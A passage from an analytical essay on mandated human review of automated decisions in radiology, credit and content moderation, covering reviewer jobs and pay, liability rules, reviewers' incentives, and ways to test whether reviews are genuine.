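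Consumer lenders handle many applications and already score them, so they could easily randomise which refusals an analyst reconsiders. However, refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so a lender can count the analyst's bad approvals but not the good borrowers she turned away. Credit bureau records would help a little, because some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, though on different terms and only if another lender accepts them. To find the good borrowers directly, the lender could lend to a small random sample of applicants whom both the model and the analyst would refuse, but this would cost money and leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay. A trial would also have to respect the right to human review, so a lender could randomise extra reviews but not withhold those that applicants request.

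Platforms could run a randomised trial more easily than anyone, since they make millions of decisions a day, but they have no equivalent of a biopsy. Whether a post breaks a rule on harassment is a judgement that no later event will confirm. A platform could have several experienced moderators independently judge a random sample of posts, including posts that nobody reported or appealed, and treat their majority view as correct. Agarwal and colleagues did much the same with specialists in their chest X-ray experiment. This would show how often one hurried moderator disagrees with a careful panel, but any mistakes she shares with the panel would count as correct decisions.

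## How many reviewer jobs exist and what they pay

A rule that requires human review also creates work for reviewers. How much work depends on the same quantities that determine the time available for each case:

Reviewers needed = (cases × share reviewed × time per case) ÷ hours per reviewer

Suppose hospitals produce 10 million scans a year, a radiologist must read every one, and each reading takes four minutes. The readings take about 667,000 hours a year. If each radiologist spends 1,500 hours a year reading, the hospitals need about 444 radiologists. They would need about 222 if only half the scans required a reader, and about 889 if every scan required two.

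Complying with the rule takes 444 people, but a mandate usually creates fewer jobs than compliance requires. A hospital that distrusted its AI would employ many of these people anyway. A mandate adds only the jobs that a deployer would otherwise cut, and it adds none if the deployer already reviews more than the law requires.

A mandate that does not set the time per case may create very little work. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours over two months on 300,000 denials, at 1.2 seconds each. That is less than half of one doctor's time over that period, assuming the same 1,500-hour year. Spending ten minutes on each denial would have taken 50,000 hours and about 200 doctors. California's statute calls for a doctor's review at either speed.

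### Why pay differs so much

The formula gives the demand for reviewers, but pay also depends on how many people are allowed to do the work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*, American doctors need a medical degree, three to nine years of further training and a state licence. If hospitals need 10% more radiologists next year, nobody can train them in time, so the hospitals bid against each other for existing ones. A platform that needs 10% more moderators can ask a contractor to hire them in any country where people speak the right language, so the wage stays about the same.

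Credit falls in between. Loan officers typically need a bachelor's degree and some on-the-job training, and only those who handle mortgages need a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Loan Officers*. The table compares American pay in May 2025. The credit analysts' figures come from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), with the median hourly wage converted to a yearly one. The last column assumes 1,500 hours of review a year and ignores overheads.

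| Occupation | Jobs | Median annual pay | Pay for a four-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28,700 | $420,860 | $18.70 |
| Credit analysts | 64,390 | about $83,500 | $3.70 |
| Loan officers | 283,000 | $76,690 | $3.40 |

Loan underwriters count as loan officers in these statistics, while the 105,420 insurance underwriters form a separate occupation. Content moderators have no category of their own, so the United States has no official count of them. The figures also cover everyone in an occupation, including people who rarely or never check a machine's decisions.

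### Radiologists after Hinton's prediction

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Mousa reports in the 2025 essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American radiologists earned an average of $520,000 that year, over 48% more than in 2015, and that vacancy rates were at a record high. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the gain in purchasing power was closer to 10%, still far from the collapse that Hinton's advice implied.

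More recent surveys also show high pay. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* cites a Medscape average of $571,000, the third highest of any specialty. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* cites a Doximity figure of $609,684, up 6.6% in a year when doctors' pay as a whole rose 2%. The official median is much lower, partly because the government's survey leaves out partners and owners in unincorporated practices.

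Employers are still looking for more radiologists. In *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, Carey describes an analysis of 4,333 American listings from the first quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every seven radiologists in the official count. The true ratio is probably lower, because one vacancy can appear on several job boards and the official count may miss some radiologists. Standard daytime posts in the analysis paid around $500,000.

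Training places have also increased. According to match data published by AuntMinnie (2026), diagnostic radiology programmes offered new doctors 1,239 places in 2026, up from 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98% of them. However, APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, reports that applicant numbers have fallen by 15.5% since 2023. Some students may have taken predictions like Hinton's seriously. The decline has so far had little effect on the supply of radiologists, because applicants still greatly outnumber places.

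It is less clear whether the number of working radiologists has grown. An employer survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 31,960 in May 2023, while the Bureau lists 28,700 jobs for 2025. These estimates come from different series, and the earlier one had a sampling error of about 5%, so they are poor evidence of a decline and no evidence of growth. The Bureau expects radiologists' jobs to increase by 3% by 2035, the same as jobs in general.

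In Britain, a shortage of reviewers has not always created jobs for them. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. Yet 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share of a year earlier, because hospitals lacked money. Hospitals and health boards still spent £362 million on outsourced reading, extra sessions and temporary staff, which the college says would pay more than 3,000 consultants. The shortfall is better read as a measure of need than of vacancies, because it rests on the college's own estimate of how many radiologists safe care requires. The college also represents the people who would fill those posts.

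### Moderators' wages, lawsuits and layoffs

Many moderators work for contractors, and platforms do not publish what those contractors pay. The best-known figures come from journalists and are several years old. The Verge reported in 2019 that Facebook moderators in Phoenix, Arizona, earned about $15 an hour. In 2022 TIME found that Facebook moderators in Nairobi, employed by the contractor Sama, took home as little as $1.50 an hour.

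Pay can also differ within one office. At a contractor in Barcelona that moderated for Meta, more than half of the workers who later lost their jobs had begun legal claims alleging pay discrimination by language and origin, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). An employer might defend such differences by pointing out that speakers of some languages are harder to find. Scarcity raises radiologists' pay in the same way, but it would not justify paying two equally fluent moderators differently because of where they were born.

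Moderators have also sued over the harm the work does to them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who had developed psychological problems. In Kenya, moderators who had worked for Sama sued Meta over their working conditions and dismissal, and in 2024 an appeal court ruled that Meta could face trial there. Such cases may improve conditions, but they also make human moderation more expensive, which gives platforms another reason to automate it.

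The layoffs of 2025 and 2026 were large:

- In Barcelona, the Canadian company Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. The main unions agreed to the terms. A smaller union, FIST, sued Telus and Meta in September 2026, alleging retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights.
- In Dublin, the contractor Covalen began consultations on up to 720 redundancies, its second major round in six months, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Covalen layoffs hit hundreds as Meta shifts to AI moderation*.
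- In Berlin, TikTok moved to replace its trust and safety team with AI and outsourced labour, and staff responded with strikes and protests, as the Guardian article *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* describes.
- Dismissed TikTok moderators are also fighting back against the company's turn to AI, according to Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

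It is hard to tell how many of these jobs AI took over. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the platforms are moving some of the work elsewhere as well as automating it. If a moderator on another continent takes over the queue of one in Dublin, the Dublin moderator loses her job but the amount of human review does not fall.

Meta's own plans are better evidence that AI is replacing people. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would rely on AI instead of firms such as Accenture. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ quotes Meta's promise to "reduce our reliance on third-party vendors" over the next few years. By November the cuts had reached Meta's own staff. Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026) quotes a Guardian report in which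 an employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people.

Meta says the change has improved moderation. In a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Employees told The Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed. These accounts could both be true, because Meta gives only an average over all languages, which can improve even if moderation in Latvian or Maltese gets worse.

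### Loan officers and credit analysts

The United States has far more loan officers than radiologists, although federal law gives no one the right to a human review of a refused loan. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of loan officers to grow by only 1%, or 3,100 jobs, by 2035, as banks close branches and software speeds up loan processing. It notes that underwriting for simple consumer loans may already be fully automated. The loan officer still guides the customer through the application, and many also have to find customers.

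Some loan officers earn a salary, and others earn commission on the loans they make. Median pay for those at car dealers is $106,000, compared with $76,690 for the whole occupation. An officer on commission who is asked to reconsider refusals earns more by approving them, while one on salary whose manager counts only completed files saves time by confirming them. A lender that wanted accurate reviews would have to avoid both arrangements. It could perhaps link a bonus to how the loans perform, as some lenders already do, though this would not penalise officers for turning away good borrowers.

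New rights to human review are unlikely to change these numbers much. Suppose refused applicants across the United States could ask for a 30-minute review and 5% of them did. Lenders would need 1% more loan officers, about 2,830 jobs, only if they refused 170 million applications a year and so had to carry out about 8.5 million reviews.

### What the American bills are for

Critics of mandated review suspect that its main purpose is to keep people employed. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), a survey of American human-in-the-loop bills, offers some support for this view. Khan writes that unions and labour advocates see these provisions as a vital protection against potential job loss. Campaigners in several states are also seeking bans on replacing teachers, court reporters, therapists, nurses and others with AI.

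But unions do not write most of the bills. Khan finds that broad coalitions, including professional associations, consumer groups and civil society organisations, back many of them. A law passed in Washington state this year requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny a health benefit. It protects patients from wrongful denials and doctors from being replaced. The support for the law doesn't show which aim mattered more to the legislators who passed it.

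Khan sorts the bills into four types. They would have very different effects on the demand for labour:

| Type | Example | Likely effect on the work required |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Virginia requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions | Small, because the review can be very short |
| Worker in command | A federal bill would let health workers override software that advises on care | Depends on whether employers allow time to disagree |
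| Greater weight for the worker's evaluation | A California bill would make employers gather their own evidence before acting on an algorithm's advice about staff | Larger, because each review takes longer |
| Protected tasks | An Illinois bill would bar AI from nursing assessments, care plans and triage | Largest, because people must do the whole task |

Legislators have passed several laws of the first type, which protect few jobs. If job protection were their only aim, they would presumably have favoured the last type. Khan warns that even a cursory review can become "an escape clause", because under some bills any human review of a health document frees the business from disclosing that it used AI.

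Some of labour's demands would also improve the review. An early version of a California bill on critical infrastructure would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept the software's recommendation. This would have protected jobs, because slower work needs more staff, and removed one cause of rubber-stamping. Asking supporters what they would do if a trial showed that reviewers introduced more errors than they corrected could separate the two motives. Those who cared only about accuracy would drop or redesign the requirement, while those who cared only about jobs would keep it. Khan mentions no bill that would require such a trial.

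Professions lobby on their own behalf too. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America urged the FDA not to rush into approving AI that works without a radiologist. The Royal College of Radiologists wants more training places, insists that radiologists should lead the use of AI, and recommends investing in tools for administrative work. Each of these proposals would protect or increase radiologists' work. The last one also fits the college's data. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use AI, and nearly three-quarters of those that use it to interpret images say it has not affected their workload.

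### Law, rising demand and the limits of AI

Employment in the three occupations does not fully fit the idea that review mandates mainly preserve jobs. If they did, employment should stay steady where the law requires review and fall where it does not.

The Digital Services Act has barred platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means since February 2024, but TikTok has still cut its EU moderators by 41% since the first half of that year. The rule covers too little of the work to prevent such cuts. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. If each moderator had 660 productive hours in that half-year (110 days of six hours), TikTok would need about 390 moderators to spend one minute on each complaint, or about 1,170 to spend three minutes. It had 3,674, so on either estimate most of them were doing work that the rule did not require a person to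 do. TikTok would still need staff for other legal duties and for every language, but it has plenty of room for further cuts.

Loan officers are the opposite case, because they hold hundreds of thousands of jobs even though hardly any mandate requires human review of loan decisions. Their employment depends on demand for loans and on how useful it is to have a person sell them.

Radiologists come closest to supporting the claim, because several laws and payment rules reserve the reading of scans for physicians. But those rules are much older than current AI systems and have changed little, so they cannot explain why pay kept rising. Growing demand is a better explanation. In Britain the number of complex scans has grown by an average of 5.9% a year over the past five years, while the workforce that reads them has grown by 3.9%. Mousa adds that faster reading can increase demand. When hospitals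 replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists became much more productive, but doctors ordered more scans, and American imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

The formula shows how quickly such growth can offset the work AI saves. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012, which found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that part of the work, the need for radiologists would fall by 18%. With 5.9% more scans each year, and the other work growing in step, the need would return to its old level in about three and a half years. For radiologists who work remotely and read scans all day, the need would fall by closer to half and take about 12 years to recover.

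The law could still explain why AI has not cut these jobs. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks it does. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes his claim that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", but says AI is not ready to do so at scale. Mousa took a similar view in 2025, when most products looked for a single condition in one kind of image and could lose up to 20 percentage points of performance on data from a different hospital. More general models would weaken this technical explanation, and the legal barriers would then matter more.

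The British workload data don't show whether AI saved little time because it isn't good enough or because a radiologist has to read the scan regardless. Eye care offers a partial test, since the FDA has allowed software to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor since 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects ophthalmologists' jobs to grow by 5% by 2035. Removing a mandate for one task apparently doesn't have to shrink a profession, but reading retinal photographs is a much smaller part of an ophthalmologist's job than reading scans is of a radiologist's.

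Insurers can require a reviewer even where the law does not. Mousa reports that malpractice insurers now often refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has checked. Many hospitals would therefore still need reviewers for insurance coverage if the legal mandate were repealed.

Where reviewers are scarce, preserving their jobs is a weak reason to require a review. At the official median wage, the 444 radiologists in the opening example would cost about $187 million a year. If half of the scans could safely go without a human reader, the mandate would require spending half of that sum on 222 people whom other hospitals are eager to hire. That many radiologists would fill about a tenth of Britain's shortfall. Moderators need protection more, since their employers can replace them easily and the work may have harmed their health. Longer notice periods, severance pay or continued counselling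 would help them more directly than a rule requiring a person to click on each complaint.

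## Who is held liable when a reviewed decision is wrong

Some critics think that deployers keep human reviewers mainly to have someone to blame. The best-known version of this idea is in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

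Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's cooling water. The operators had to infer its level from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the coverage focused on them and largely ignored the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

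Elish sees the same risk for the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

### Doctorow's radiologist and Oregon's form

In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2023) makes a similar argument about radiology. He says a radiologist should spend as long on each X-ray as before, then check whether the AI agrees and look again if it doesn't. Used this way, AI would make radiology more accurate and more expensive, but vendors sell it as a way to cut staff.

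In a June 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *How to Think About AI*, Doctorow imagined a hospital with ten radiologists who each read 100 X-rays a day. The AI vendor proposes that the hospital dismiss nine of them and have the tenth approve the AI's reports. When the AI misses something and a patient dies, the hospital blames the tenth radiologist. Doctorow calls this person an "accountability sink", a term he takes from the writer Dan Davies. *The Reverse Centaur* (Blodgett, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the radiologist's job is really "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes".

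Doctorow's figures give the last radiologist about 29 seconds per X-ray in an eight-hour day, so his phrase about clicking OK a hundred times a minute is an exaggeration. Still, 29 seconds is very little time for someone who answers for every miss. He concedes that radiologists are now scarce enough to dictate how hospitals use AI, so he is describing what vendors want, not what has already happened.

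According to the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a state employee should be able to say honestly, before releasing an AI system's output, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me", and be "okay with that". But Oregon lets each agency decide whether to log reviews, and often accepts an existing sign-off, such as closing a ticket, as proof of review. For repetitive work such as converting scanned pages to text, checking a sample may be enough, so an employee could take responsibility for pages she never saw.

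The form can be read more charitably, since the statement belongs to an example about low-risk internal work and Oregon also tells the reviewer to verify names, dates, amounts and any other facts that could cause harm. People may well check a document more carefully if they have to stand behind it. The statement probably puts a careless reviewer's job at more risk than her savings, because Oregon law generally requires the state to defend and indemnify employees who are sued over their work.

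### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

A patient can sue a radiologist personally for malpractice, but must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. Malpractice insurance usually pays the damages, but in the United States the payment is recorded in a federal database that hospitals consult when they hire. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone uses them (BMJ Future Health, 2026), which makes the reviewing clinician an obvious defendant.

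A hospital that blames its own radiologist may still have to pay, because American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. It has a better chance of avoiding liability if the radiologist works for an independent practice. Doctorow's argument therefore fits the AI vendor better than the hospital, since the vendor can say that a qualified physician made the diagnosis.

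In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects whether people blame a radiologist for a missed diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the design and results. The researchers asked 652 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 others to judge one who had missed a cancer. Each participant read one of five versions of the case and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

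| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who contradicted a correct AI were held liable more often than those who worked without one. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not clearly protect them. The share held liable fell from 56.3% to 50%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Information about the AI's error rates made a finding of liability considerably less likely in the brain bleed case, but had a much smaller effect in the cancer case.

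The participants may have been fair, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning had more reason to look again than one who never received a warning. But jurors see only the alert she should have heeded, not those she rightly dismissed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" but sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes. Real figures on the AI's mistakes could help a defence a great deal. In Germany's PRAIM study, about nine in ten of the AI's safety-net alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

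Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 people that changed only how the radiologist worked. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants found that she had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, after the alert, compared with 53% when she read it before the alert and again afterwards.

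The second procedure is almost exactly the one Doctorow recommended in 2023. It gives the radiologist some legal protection but takes more of her time, so a hospital that bought AI to save time may not allow it. Reading first also may not catch more errors, since answering first did not help in the heart-sound trial.

Participants in both experiments read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. The participants judged only missed findings, so their answers don't show how they would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for needless tests.

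### Lenders and platforms

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a rejected applicant who alleges discrimination normally sues the lender, whether software, a credit analyst or both made the decision. The lender can discipline the analyst, but blaming her doesn't defeat the applicant's claim. The lender may have to pay for the applicant's losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case. In a class action, punitive damages are limited to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

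Moderators are even less likely to be sued. In the United States, Section 230 blocks most claims over moderation. In the EU, the Digital Services Act puts the duties on the platform, which risks fines of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and claims for compensation from users. Outsiders rarely learn who reviewed a post, so public anger also falls on the company. The moderator's risk comes from her employer, which may discipline or dismiss her if her quality score is too low. Elish's concept fits in one respect, because a moderator with a minute per case and no say over the rules can still lose her job over the result, but her dismissal doesn't protect the platform from regulators or users.

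### How contracts and Colorado's law divide the cost

Developers and deployers can use contracts to decide which of them ultimately pays. A vendor may cap its liability, promise to cover certain claims against the customer (an *indemnity*), or require the customer to check every output. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for AI under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the hospital has to pay a patient $2 million, it can recover at most $100,000 of that from the vendor. The contract doesn't prevent the patient from suing the vendor directly, but she may struggle to prove that the vendor was at fault.

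Financial companies use such terms too. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer.

Colorado restricts this kind of bargaining in discrimination cases. Under the AI act described earlier, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's contribution. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as the developer intended or agreed. The act also voids contract terms that would shift liability for a company's own part in unlawful discrimination to the other party, although companies may still insure themselves. A lender cannot defend itself by pointing out that software was involved.

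If a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the lender 70% at fault, the lender owes $70,000 and the developer $30,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant loses that $30,000 unless existing law makes each company liable for the whole sum. She can bring such a claim under older discrimination law, even though only the attorney general can enforce the act's review duties.

The act does not assign any fault to the reviewer. Since she works for the lender, a court would probably count a careless review against the lender. The developer could argue that the lender's trained reviewer had the authority to override the score and failed to use it. Adding a reviewer may therefore move part of the cost from the developer to the deployer, here the lender, without the reviewer paying anything.

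These rules cover only discrimination. They would not decide who pays for a missed tumour.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) deals with injuries and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

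Suppose an AI and a radiologist both miss a tumour, and the delay costs the patient €500,000. If the AI was defective, the patient can claim the full sum from its manufacturer. Under Article 13, a third party's "act or omission" does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the radiologist should count as a third party. A contract with the hospital cannot limit what the manufacturer owes the patient either. The manufacturer may try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law, but it still loses much of the protection that Doctorow thinks it gets from the radiologist's signature.

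The patient still has to prove that the AI was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An AI that finds nine in ten cancers isn't obviously defective just because it misses the tenth. But once her claim is plausible, the directive requires the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

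The duty to consider "reasonably foreseeable use" could matter if a manufacturer argues that its AI was safe because the instructions told radiologists to check every result. The patient could answer that automation bias is well known, so the manufacturer should have foreseen that some radiologists would follow wrong outputs. No court has yet ruled on this argument under the new directive.

A deployer, such as a hospital, may also take on a manufacturer's liability if it develops its own AI, sells a system under its own name or substantially modifies one.

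The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it doesn't help an applicant who was wrongly refused a loan or, in most cases, a user whose post was removed. The applicant may be able to claim compensation from the lender or scoring agency under data protection law instead.

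A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue companies for negligent use of AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. Brando Benifei, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* As of October, lawmakers disagreed about bringing the rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

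### The reviewer's incentive to override

None of these laws determines how a reviewer will behave, because her behaviour depends on what she personally stands to lose. Let *q* be the chance that the machine is wrong in a particular case, *A* her penalty for accepting an error, and *B* her penalty for a wrong override. Penalties include lost time, damage to her reputation and disciplinary action, as well as money. If she accepts the output, her expected penalty is *qA*. If she overrides it, her expected penalty is (1 − *q*)*B*. Overriding therefore pays when

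*qA* > (1 − *q*)*B*, or equivalently *q* > *B*/(*A* + *B*)

With *A* = 10 and *B* = 1, she should override once the chance of an error exceeds 9%. With the penalties swapped, she should wait until it exceeds 91%. A radiologist can face both thresholds in one morning. If a missed cancer costs her ten times as much as a needless recall, the threshold depends on what the AI tells her:

| AI's output | *A* | *B* | Override if the chance of an error exceeds |
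|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 (missed cancer) | 1 (needless recall) | 9% |
| Suspicious | 1 (needless recall) | 10 (missed cancer) | 91% |

She will readily add a recall that the AI didn't suggest, but will rarely dismiss one that it did. A moderator whose auditors penalise both kinds of mistake equally has a threshold of 50%, provided overriding takes no extra work. A credit analyst may get no penalty for confirming a wrong refusal, since nobody finds out that the applicant would have repaid, while a loan she approves against the model's advice may visibly default. *A* is then close to zero, and she has almost no personal reason to override a refusal.

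A threshold of 91% is right for patients if a missed cancer also harms them ten times as much as a needless recall. If it harms them five times as much, the threshold should be 83%, and if 50 times, 98%. A decision is *defensive* when the reviewer's own penalties lead her to choose something worse for the person affected.

### Careful reviews and defensive ones

Defenders of personal liability reply that people check more carefully when they face penalties for mistakes. The formula partly supports this. Suppose a machine errs in 2% of cases, *A* is 10 and *B* is 1. A reviewer who approves everything without looking has an expected penalty of 0.2 per case, so a careful look that would reveal every error is worth up to 0.2 to her. Doubling both penalties doubles that amount and gives her a stronger reason to look.

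Raising only *A* works less well. Once *A* passes 49, overriding everything without looking carries a lower expected penalty (0.98) than approving everything, and raising *A* further gives her no more reason to examine the case. An employer would presumably notice a reviewer who overrode every output, but she could still override far too often in doubtful cases. And no penalty can make her examine a file properly if her employer allows her only a few seconds.

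Bauer develops a version of the reply for companies. Customers can't see whether a provider's human oversight is real, but the provider can promise to pay if its service fails. A provider with capable reviewers expects fewer failures, so it can afford a larger promise. The promise must also make up for failures that customers can't prove, so if they can prove only half, the provider has to offer at least twice the loss. In Bauer's model, American courts would enforce only ordinary compensation, which is too little to distinguish good providers from bad ones. Insurers' exclusions for generative AI, introduced in January 2026, also reduce what providers can credibly promise. Bauer's result is theoretical, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as a reason to enforce larger payments.

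The mock-juror experiments give some reason to expect individual reviewers to decide defensively. The patient with the brain bleed suffered the same harm in every version of the case, yet far more participants blamed the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed. If her penalty rises in proportion, it would be about 1.5 times as large for a miss the AI had flagged as for one the AI had missed too. She would then need to be about 94% sure that an alert was false before dismissing it, up from 91%. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then undergo extra tests and worry more, and everyone pays more for health care.

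These experiments measured jurors' judgements, not radiologists' behaviour. Better evidence on how doctors behave comes from American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice but their family members could. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in a 2019 study and found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the care that liability encouraged therefore seems to have protected doctors more than patients. The study did not involve AI, and ordering extra tests differs from paying extra attention to a scan, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reviewer who fears a lawsuit will make better decisions.

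## How to test whether a review is real and how to improve it

Penalties can make reviewers more careful only if someone can tell a careful review from a rubber stamp. A deployer or regulator can check how often a reviewer overrides the machine, how long she takes, and how often she agrees with a blind second reviewer. The most direct measure is how often she catches the error in *seeded test cases*, which are cases with a known machine error that the deployer slips into her queue.

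### What an override rate can prove

Suppose a machine errs in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors. Each case then has a 1% chance of ending in a correct override, so the chance of no correct overrides in 500 cases is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%. A reviewer who never overrides the machine in 500 cases is therefore very unlikely to be catching half of its errors. Even a reviewer who catches 30% of them would go 500 cases without a correct override only about 5% of the time.

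The probability that the reviewer is doing her job also depends on what her manager had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not the 0.7%. If nine in ten reviewers catch half of the errors and one in ten approves everything, a record of approving every case raises the chance that she is a rubber stamp from 10% to about 94%.

This test works only if the deployer knows roughly how often the machine errs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That is too strict for a short record. If the machine errs in 0.1% of cases, a reviewer who catches half of the errors has a 78% chance of making no correct override in 500 cases. The evidence would be as strong as in the first example only after about 10,000 cases. A record with no overrides also doesn't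 show whether the reviewer never looked at the cases or examined them carefully and missed the errors. The affected person is no better off with the second kind of reviewer, but that reviewer needs training rather than discipline.

A high override rate proves much less. The table compares three reviewers of yes-or-no decisions by a machine that errs in 2% of cases.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Final decisions that are correct | Detection rate | False override rate |
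|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes 5% of outputs at random | 5% | 93.2% | 5% | 5% |
| Catches half of the errors, wrongly changes 0.5% of correct outputs | 1.49% | 98.51% | 50% | 0.5% |

As in the earlier example of a harmful reviewer, the worst of the three reviewers has the highest override rate. A regulator that required an override rate of at least 3% would pass her and fail the only useful reviewer. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about high correction rates and recommends reading individual cases as well as the figures.

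An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was. But the 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often VioGén was wrong. If it was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers may have corrected every error, but if it was wrong in 20%, they left at least three-quarters of its errors in place.

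An average can also hide a group of people who get no real review. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a hiring example in *Meaningful human involvement*. A manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but may reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. A deployer should therefore calculate override rates and review times separately for refusals.

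### Review times and blind second opinions

A very short review time can show that nobody read the file, but review time alone can't confirm that somebody did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests comparing reviewers' times across cases and over time, and tracking whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Attention may be slipping if reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or if complex cases take no longer than simple ones. These patterns justify testing a reviewer but don't prove carelessness, since the clinicians in the knee study became both faster and more accurate with AI.

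A blind second reviewer examines the case without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's answer. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second reviewer checks the first reviewer's decision and may defer to it, as the first deferred to the machine.

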